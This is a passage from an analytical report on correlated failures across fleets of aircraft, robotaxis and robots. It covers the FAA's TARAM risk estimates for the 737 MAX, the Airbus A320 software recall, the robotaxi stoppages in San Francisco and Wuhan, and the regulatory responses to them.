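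The two regulators differ most over whether analysis can replace a backup. ONR generally wants a simple hardware backup for the most important functions, whereas an American applicant may do without one by showing that the risk is small. The American approach saves money and keeps the design simpler where a failure would do little harm. But if the harm could be great, the risk assessment depends on an estimate of how often the software fails, which engineers find hard to establish. An applicant does not need this estimate if it assumes that the software fails and shows that the plant would still be safe. Similarly, a robot developer could assume that the policy gives the worst possible command and calculate how much harm the machine could then do to a person nearby.

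The NRC also normally requires main control room displays and controls that are independent of the digital system, so that operators can monitor the reactor and start critical safety functions themselves. For robots, the equivalent would be a stop command that works without the policy. Operators could not send it to thousands of machines one by one, so it would have to reach the whole fleet at once. The command itself would then be a common cause of failure, because a false one could stop every robot wherever it was.

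## Aircraft fleets: the 737 MAX estimate and the 2025 Airbus software recall

Aviation regulators oversee thousands of aircraft built to the same design, whereas a nuclear regulator can judge one reactor at a time. Before a new type can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than one in a billion per flight hour. This limit is the same whether the manufacturer sells 50 aircraft or 5,000. If somebody later discovers a defect, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how many people it could kill across the whole fleet.

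The two tests can give very different results. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each carrying 180 people and flying ten hours a day for 30 years, would log about 526 million flight hours. A failure that destroys an aircraft once in a billion flight hours would cause an average of about 0.5 crashes and 95 deaths in that fleet. That failure rate would just meet the certification limit, but the expected deaths would be about 30 times the level at which the FAA would normally treat a known defect as a safety issue.

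### How the FAA adds up the harm from a defect

The FAA's method is called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The agency issued a handbook for it in 2011 and has drafted a replacement, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. If the rate of failure doesn't change as the aircraft age, the number of deaths to expect without a mandatory correction is

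R = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO.

- F is how often the dangerous condition occurs per flight hour.
- U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, Σ is the number of aircraft and T is the number of days they will remain in service. Multiplied together, they give the fleet's total flight hours.
- CP is the conditional probability that the condition leads to an accident.
- FIR is the fatal injury ratio, calculated from past accidents of the same kind. It is the number of deaths, including those on the ground, divided by the number of people aboard.
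- EO is the number of people exposed aboard each aircraft, usually its full capacity.

Without EO, the formula gives "weighted events", which are roughly equivalent to accidents that kill everybody aboard.

Σ normally covers every affected aircraft worldwide, whoever owns it. It includes aircraft not yet built, unless the manufacturer plans to correct the defect in production.

A design error is present on every flight, so it has no frequency of its own. The engineer instead sets F to the frequency of a later event in the chain that leads to the accident, such as the failure of a sensor that the faulty software depends on. If that event has never happened, the engineer can estimate its frequency by dividing 0.693 by the number of hours flown so far. At that rate, the fleet would have had a 50% chance of flying those hours without the event.

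The draft handbook compares the results with these guidelines.

| Measure | Guideline | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life, for aircraft with at least 150 people | 3 | Whether the defect is a safety issue |
| Weighted events over the same period, for smaller aircraft | 0.02 | Whether the defect is a safety issue |
| Risk to one person aboard, per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | Whether the defect is a safety issue |
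| Expected deaths before the correction is complete, for aircraft with at least 150 people | 3, or 1 for the first response to a fatal airline crash | How long the correction may take |
| Risk to one person aboard before the correction, per flight hour | 1 in a million | Whether to take urgent action |
| Risk to one person aboard before the correction, per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | Whether to stop carrying passengers |

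The guidelines don't compel the FAA to act, although the agency expects risk to be the main consideration. They give no extra weight to large accidents. For aircraft with at least 150 people aboard, the permitted number of accidents is inversely proportional to the number of people, as with a criterion line with a slope of -1. Smaller aircraft all have the same limit of 0.02 weighted events.

### The estimate after the Lion Air crash

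On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on one such sensor at a time and repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to counteract such unwanted movements.

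FAA engineers completed a TARAM estimate on 3 December. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, listed the main assumptions in its final report of September 2020. The FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly over a fleet life of 30 years and that one in 100 pilots would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. It used a fatal injury ratio of 1.05, meaning that a crash would kill everyone aboard and five people on the ground for every 100 aboard. The result was 15.4 accidents and 2,921 deaths, according to the FAA's form, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) published in a hearing record.

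| Step in the estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Unwanted MCAS activations over the fleet's life | about 1,540 |
| Chance that the pilots fail to react properly | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal accidents | 15.4 |
| People aboard each aircraft | about 180 |
| Deaths per accident, including people on the ground | about 190 |
| Total deaths | 2,921 |

(We derived the number of activations and the number of people aboard from the other figures.)

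The 15.4 accidents were about 770 times the guideline of 0.02. However, if each aircraft flew ten hours a day, the risk to a person aboard was about 3 in 100 million per flight hour. That is less than a third of the guideline for individual risk, so a regulator that looked only at individual risk would have had no reason to act.

The committee describes the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. That is the average for a fleet of 4,800, but airlines had only 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. At the same accident rate per aircraft, a fleet of 387 would have a fatal crash about once every 24 years.

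Boeing's TARAM worksheet from November 2018 used a fleet of 560, the number of aircraft Boeing expected to be flying before it corrected the software. With the FAA's other assumptions, 560 aircraft would have about 1.8 crashes over 30 years. This sounds much less alarming than 15 crashes, but it is still 90 times the guideline.

### Why the MAX kept flying

The FAA decided that Boeing had to change the software. It let the aircraft fly in the meantime because it expected about two deaths before the correction was complete, below a guideline of three. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. In late November 2018, a Boeing official had told pilots that the fix might take about six weeks.

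On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another unwanted MCAS activation, killing 157 people. From the FAA's estimate and the number of aircraft in service, we calculate that the chance of a second crash by then was about 1.2%. An event that unlikely can happen, but a second crash would have been about ten times as likely if one in ten pilots failed to react properly instead of one in 100.

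There was already evidence that pilots might do worse than the FAA assumed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about the test.

Expected deaths in TARAM are proportional to CP, so if the FAA had assumed that one in ten pilots would fail, it would have expected about 20 deaths before the correction instead of two. That would have far exceeded the guideline. The decision to keep the MAX flying therefore depended on a judgement about pilots for which the FAA had little evidence.

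Two days after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis that put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the guideline, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, which describes a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An official noted that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The December estimate would have put that chance at about 0.7% for 387 aircraft. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the inspector general believed that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its engineers.

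When the December estimate became public a year later, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety, as Koenig reported for the Associated Press. Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA after the crashes, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. In a later written answer, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the reliance on pilots, saying they are part of the system.

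The committee also objected that an FAA review had found MCAS compliant with the certification rules. It argued that if an aircraft could comply and still be unsafe, the rules needed to change.

Congress also had the method reviewed. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reported that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the reviewers criticised using subjective judgements in place of data. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA update the handbook and review its guidelines.

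The draft handbook addresses some of this. It recommends that engineers recalculate the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, particularly how reliably people respond. It also sets a stricter guideline of one expected death for the first response to a fatal airline crash. Even with the FAA's optimistic assumption about pilots, the MAX would have exceeded that guideline in December 2018.

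### The Airbus A320 recall

The 2025 Airbus case began on 30 October, when the nose of a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped in smooth air at 35,000 feet on a flight from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft's path within about five seconds, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet. Nobody died, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

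JetBlue traced the problem to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2026) reproduces Airbus's explanation that one model of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. According to Stocktwits' *Inside the Airbus A320 Recall This Weekend*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said a software update had introduced the vulnerability.

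FlightLogic counted about 6,000 affected aircraft. On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus alerted the airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

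Most aircraft could return to an earlier software version through a quick update from the cockpit. About 1,000 older ones were expected to need new hardware, according to Bloomberg's sources in Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction, so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of the fleet in about three days.

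Regulators could demand such a fast correction from Airbus operators because a safer version of the software already existed. Every 737 MAX had entered service with MCAS, so Boeing had no earlier version to restore, and the FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020. Pilots had a chance to counteract MCAS, but they could do little if a sudden elevator movement broke an Airbus aircraft. Robotaxi companies can correct software even faster because they can send a new version to every vehicle over the air.

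The cause of the JetBlue incident is still uncertain, despite the quick recall. In its preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says only that Airbus identified the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor. The report does not mention solar radiation. Investigators had examined the computers at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other parts for testing, and the investigation was still open.

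If Airbus's explanation is correct, the fault was potentially more dangerous than the one in MCAS because a strong solar storm can expose many aircraft to radiation within the same few hours, whereas angle-of-attack sensors fail on different aircraft at different times.

An incident without deaths can justify grounding thousands of aircraft. Suppose such an upset occurs once in 10 million flight hours and one in 100 upsets destroys the aircraft. If 6,000 aircraft each fly ten hours a day for 30 years, the fleet would have about 66 upsets and 0.66 crashes on average. With 180 people aboard each aircraft, that is about 118 expected deaths, nearly 40 times the FAA's guideline.

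### Counting deaths by their cause

The FAA adds together all the deaths it expects from one unsafe condition, even if the crashes happen years apart and on different continents. The British criterion for major hazards covers deaths in a single event, so it would treat each crash separately. The FAA's TARAM estimate for the MAX was 2,921 deaths from one condition, which would appear on an F-N graph as an accident with about 190 deaths roughly every two years.

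This way of counting captures the total harm a fault can do across a large fleet. When the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, Southwest Airlines had 34 MAX aircraft. By the FAA's estimate, a fleet of 34 would have a fatal crash about once in 275 years, so assessing one airline at a time could have made the risk look small. The guideline also stays at three deaths however many aircraft have the defect, so if 4,800 aircraft have it instead of 48, the permitted accident rate per flight hour is a hundred times lower. British advisers made a similar choice when they set the same risk limit for every port regardless of its traffic.

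TARAM does not penalise correlation itself, though. A part that breaks independently in each aircraft counts as one condition, and so does a software error that acts in all of them at once. The imaginary robot fleets A and B each have 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.3 over 30 years, so both pass. A regulator who considers ten deaths in one minute worse than ten deaths over ten years would need an additional rule. The stricter guideline after a fatal crash does shorten the time allowed for a correction, so the first accident serves as a warning.

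The method also depends on what counts as one condition. A manufacturer cannot improve its result by dividing the fleet into smaller groups, because the FAA normally adds the groups' risks together. But ten separate defects each get their own allowance of three deaths. Engineers can usually tell a faulty sensor from a cracked bracket, but robot errors can be harder to separate. If one robot walks into glass doors and another misjudges stairs because of the same gap in the policy's training data, these could count as one defect or two. The answer would affect how many deaths the guideline allows a robot fleet.

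## Robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a robotaxi can stop when its software fails, and designers usually treat stopping as the safe response. Between December 2025 and March 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan. Officials in the two cities reported no deaths, but in San Francisco the stopped cars delayed an ambulance and fire engines.

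### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can safely proceed, then waits for the answer. The employee advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog.

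In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company noticed no serious problem for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and cars began to wait at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

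The cars recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than four such signals for every long stop. That rate would be tolerable for one car, but in a fleet of hundreds it blocked junctions across the affected area.

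SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a stopped Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, although the city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called Waymo about that car at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

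Well before the surge in requests, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car so that other units could get through. But most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

### Remote help is a shared resource

Experts quoted by Axios at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's account suggests that too few people were available to answer requests. If so, a second mobile network would have made little difference.

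A simple model shows why a team that looks large enough can suddenly fall far behind. Suppose 800 cars each send a request once every 80 minutes on average, and the team can answer 20 requests a minute. It normally receives ten a minute, or 600 an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about 24, so chance alone will practically never bring it near the limit of 1,200, and the company might conclude that it employs too many people.

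Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the team can handle. A queue grows until half the fleet is standing still and the cars still moving send only 20 requests a minute.

| Cars in the affected area | Cars moving | Cars waiting for an answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | nearly all | almost none | very short |
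| 800 | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

Once the team reaches its limit, every car added to the fleet means one more stationary car. Hiring in proportion to the fleet keeps the wait the same, but doubling both cars and employees would still double the number of stationary cars, from 400 to 800. The model's figures are illustrative, and Waymo's cars did better than the model's, with about two long stops each in 11 hours.

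The emergency hotline was also a shared resource. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The power cut had increased emergency calls to the city by about 40%, so dispatchers had less time than usual to wait.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that poor handling of the queue of requests could have lengthened the delays. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An employee who responds to a boxed-in car cannot get it moving until someone has dealt with the car in front, so a system that treats each car as independent will not answer the requests in a useful order.

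Waymo says it now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there need fewer confirmations. In the model, halving the request rate would just keep all 800 cars moving. These changes deal specifically with power cuts, but an earthquake could also block roads and bring down mobile networks. That is why Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the power cut "a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

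Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well during smaller power cuts. But every car followed the same rule, so it acted as a shared fault when a larger power cut triggered it after the fleet had grown.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Wuhan, in central China, is one of the main cities for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin Global reports a local fleet of more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of them stopped.

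One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. A journey of about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After half an hour, the car played a recorded message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some stopped cars, but police reported no injuries.

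The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a Chinese commentary published in July, states that the cars lost this connection and that the loss triggered each car's minimal-risk response, which was to stop where it was. It estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped.

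Baidu has not confirmed that explanation. On 1 April its customer service staff confirmed that the company had suspended the service throughout Wuhan. The next day the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. By then the cars had been back in service for about a month, in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city.

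In August the company updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a car. The notice lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks of the shared service. People in other vehicles or waiting for an ambulance, however, do not accept any such notice.

Baidu's silence makes it hard to know what other companies should learn. A backup server might be enough if a central server failed, but it would not help if the cars stopped because of a mistake in software that checks the connection. It is also unclear why most of the fleet apparently kept going, and knowing this would help estimate how large the next stoppage could be.

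The operators also had different amounts of warning in the two events. In San Francisco, the power had been out for hours before requests began to pile up, and Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after that. A lost cloud connection can stop many cars within minutes, so a company would have to prepare its cars for one in advance.

### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

A minimal risk condition, such as a stop, is meant to be safer than driving on. It usually is for one car with a broken sensor on a quiet street, but it may not be on an elevated expressway. Zhu therefore argued that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside.

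For four years, Smith has been pressing for a minimum safety standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a Level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car may belong in Level 3 if it waits for remote help in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop.

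Cars that each stop in a reasonable place can still be dangerous together, because they can block the ways around one another. Suppose a city has 2,000 junctions. An ambulance's normal route passes through 20 of them, and an alternative route passes through 20 others. A car that stops at a random junction has a 1% chance of blocking the normal route, but the ambulance can then take the alternative. If 100 cars stop one at a time over a year, no ambulance has both routes blocked, but if all 100 stop at once, about 41% of ambulances do.

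The designer of a single car would compare the danger of driving on with the danger of one stationary car. A fleet's designer should compare all the affected cars driving on with all of them stopping, and may find that a different response is best. For example, a car without a connection might continue slowly to the nearest parking space, which adds a little risk for its passenger but keeps the road open.

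### Measuring a stoppage in which nobody dies

Neither event would appear on an F-N curve. That would still be true if the cars had blocked ten times as many junctions, as long as nobody died. A regulator could draw other measures from San Francisco's figures.

| Measure | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Includes stops in ordinary congestion |
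| Stops that ended with manual retrieval | up to 64 | Includes cars parked out of traffic |
| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42, against 6 a week earlier | Busy staff did not record everything |
| Incidents in which a car blocked a bus or tram | 7 | Same |
| Fire department responses obstructed | 3 | Same |

A regulator could keep the form of the F-N curve but plot how often V or more vehicles stop at once. This would be easy to check against the companies' records, and large stoppages happen often enough to give some data. But the curve would not show how much harm the stoppages did, since one car blocking the entrance to a fire station could do far more harm than 100 in a car park.

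Total time stopped, in vehicle-hours, is more informative than a count of stops. San Francisco's 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 vehicle-hours. Wuhan's total would be about 200 if all 100 cars had been stuck for two hours, though many probably moved sooner. Neither figure accounts for where the cars stood. For the public, the delay to ambulances and fire engines is a better measure, and according to San Francisco's records, dispatchers can sometimes time it to the minute.

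Delays can also be converted into expected deaths. Suppose an earthquake stops so many cars that 100 ambulances arrive late, and each delay raises the patient's chance of dying by two percentage points. The stoppage would then cause two deaths on average. If such a stoppage happened once in 50 years, accidents with two or more deaths would happen about once in 84 years, more than twice as often as the extended British line allows. This estimate depends on the assumed effect of a delay, which is far greater for a cardiac arrest than for a broken wrist. It would also be hard to confirm afterwards, since a patient who dies after a late ambulance is usually recorded as dying from illness or injury.

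Each of these measures requires data that cities often lack. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the total number of stops but maintains that its regular reports on stoppages are confidential. San Francisco therefore does not know how long each stop lasted or how close it was to a fire station. The city has asked the commission to reject such claims because the stops take place on public roads.

### Faults found one incident at a time

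Other faults shared by Waymo's cars were triggered at different times in different cars. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its recalls in 2025 and 2026 also covered cars that failed to stop for school buses and cars that drove onto flooded roads.

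Such faults show up sooner in a large fleet, but more incidents can happen before the company corrects them. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of ramp closure once in 500,000 miles and always mishandles it. On average, the first incident will come after five weeks in a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week, and after about a day in one that drives four million. If the correction takes three weeks, the small fleet will have an average of 0.6 further incidents in that time and the large one 24.

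One update can correct the whole fleet, whereas thousands of human drivers would each have to learn the same lesson. But an update can leave part of a problem unsolved. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. This happened less than five months after the recall, so either the correction was incomplete or the cars had a related fault that had not appeared in the June incidents.

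Waymo said the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from that month, reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

That is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average, but it does not rule out shared faults. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000. A single fault that put 100 cars into injury crashes on one evening would raise the total to 280, still 72% fewer than human drivers would have. An average over years of driving can therefore look excellent just before or even just after a fleet-wide disaster. Baidu's figures have the same limitation.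 Its founder, Robin Li, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). A stoppage without injuries would not change a count of injury crashes.

The low crash rate is also a reason for regulators not to take cars off the road too readily. If the 82% reduction applies to the journeys affected, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes over the distance in which robotaxis would have 18. A restriction limited to the situation the cars mishandle, such as California's bar on freeway driving, avoids much of this harm. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A fault in a shared service is harder to isolate this way because it can affect cars on every kind of road.

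### China's permit freeze and new standard

China responded to the stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan by limiting the growth of every company's fleet. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Companies, including Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, could not expand their fleets or begin new test projects.

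Freezing the whole industry makes sense if other companies' cars depend on a remote connection in the same way. It also keeps a possible stoppage from growing while officials investigate. But the freeze did not by itself make the existing cars less dependent on a shared service, and it penalised any competitor whose cars could already cope without one. The authorities were allowing robotaxis again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026).

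A new mandatory standard addresses the dependence. According to 数智研究社, the version that drafters completed in June 2026 requires a driving system to control the car sensibly by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. The government published the final standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

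The rule in the draft would remove a common cause of failure without requiring anyone to estimate how often the connection fails. A tester could disconnect a car and watch what it does. But testing one car would not show what happens when hundreds lose their connection together. They could still cause a jam if they all drove to the same few parking places.

Lawmakers also began to consider a revised road traffic law on 25 August. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) links the proposal to the Wuhan stoppage. According to FintecDaily, the law would penalise manufacturers or importers for traffic offences that occur while the automated system is on, unless they prove that the system was not responsible. This would give the company that can correct a shared fault a reason to look for it, but a fine for each offence might not reflect the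 extra harm when 100 cars commit it together.

### What San Francisco asked for

San Francisco wants California to make robotaxi companies prepare emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets. Under its proposal, a company would consult the city about the plan, test it in joint exercises and update it when the fleet or service area grows. The transportation agency argues that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, also want companies to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

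Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address. It said its cars had handled most dark signals successfully and that it had already made improvements. That answers whether the cars can cross a dark junction, but it is less convincing about the shared parts of the system, because the city had waited on the same hotline before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

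Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company and the city agreed that first responders had to move disabled robotaxis too often. In May, at the request of California Public Utilities Commission staff, Waymo gave more information about how it protects riders during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

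Fleet size is a reasonable trigger for stricter rules because a larger fleet can block more roads at once. A threshold would be simple to enforce, but it would miss a danger that several small companies share. If five companies with 200 cars each rented the same cloud service, none would reach a threshold of 500, yet one failure of that service could stop all 1,000 cars.

### UN Regulation No. 185

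On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the procedure described by the United Nations (2026), it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

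The regulation relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied on these requirements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), a companion regulation for countries with a different approval system takes the same approach instead of stating performance figures. Neither regulation therefore sets a numerical target for fleet-wide failures.

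Monitoring after release works well for shared faults that are triggered at different times and places. A manufacturer that collects reports from every country can notice that a car in Phoenix and one in London made the same mistake, much as aviation regulators combine reports of a defect from all airlines. Monitoring is less useful for a sudden stoppage, because hundreds of cars may have already stopped by the time the first report arrives.

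Proposals to amend the regulation suggest that it does not fully cover such events. In October 2026, before the regulation had taken effect, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs's record of the drafters' meeting. The United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for how a vehicle performs when it does not get expected remote support. In a second paper, the United Kingdom raised open questions about the definition of a minimal risk condition and what must happen after a vehicle enters one, including reporting.

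A recovery plan would have been useful in both cities. It would need to specify who can order the fleet to clear the road, how the cars receive that order if the network is down, and how many people can retrieve cars that do not respond. The manufacturer could rehearse these steps without knowing which fault would require them.

In some newer cars, one AI model handles the whole driving task, from interpreting the camera images to choosing the action. Japan warned in a paper at the same meeting that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or find its root cause. They would then struggle to tell whether two crashes came from one shared fault or two unrelated ones.

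## Shared policies in robots: evidence that errors are correlated

After a robot accident, investigators will want to know whether other copies of the policy would have made the same mistake. There can be many copies. In Waymo's June 2026 recall, nearly 4,000 cars had the same fault. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, along with an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements, and AgiBot, a Chinese maker of humanoid and other robots, announced its 5,000th in December 2025. These two totals are less useful as estimates of fleet size because each covers several kinds of machine with different software.

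A developer can run the policy in a data centre, which receives the robots' camera images and sends back actions. Replacing the model there changes every robot's behaviour without sending new weights to each one, but a failure in the data centre can stop all the robots.

### Ninety-six robots with one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots used a data centre in this way as they practised manual tasks and pooled what they learned. The researchers started from π0, a general robot model that turns images, joint positions and a written instruction into actions. They trained a policy for each of five tasks, first on human demonstrations and then on corrections by human operators.

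After that, the robots practised without demonstrations or corrections. People only reset the table and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the training program took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It gave the actions from those moments more weight in the next update, which went to the whole fleet.

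The researchers tested the policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts per robot for each task. Success rates ranged from 93.3% for assembling a stool to 99.2% for arranging flowers. The longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, takes two to three minutes.

| Robots that practised phone packaging | Test robot 1, successes out of 60 | Test robot 2, successes out of 60 | Success rate |
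|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47 | 48 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 32 | 29 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 45 | 40 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 53 | 51 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 56 | 55 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 57 | 57 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 59 | 59 | 98.3% |

Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet produced more experience. With only four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. A developer who sent out that update without a staged rollout would have made every robot less reliable.

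Two failures in 120 attempts are also consistent with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. During the training run, the 96 robots completed 24 attempts a minute. At that pace, a policy with a 98.3% success rate would fail about once every two and a half minutes somewhere in the fleet. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as a misplaced charging cable.

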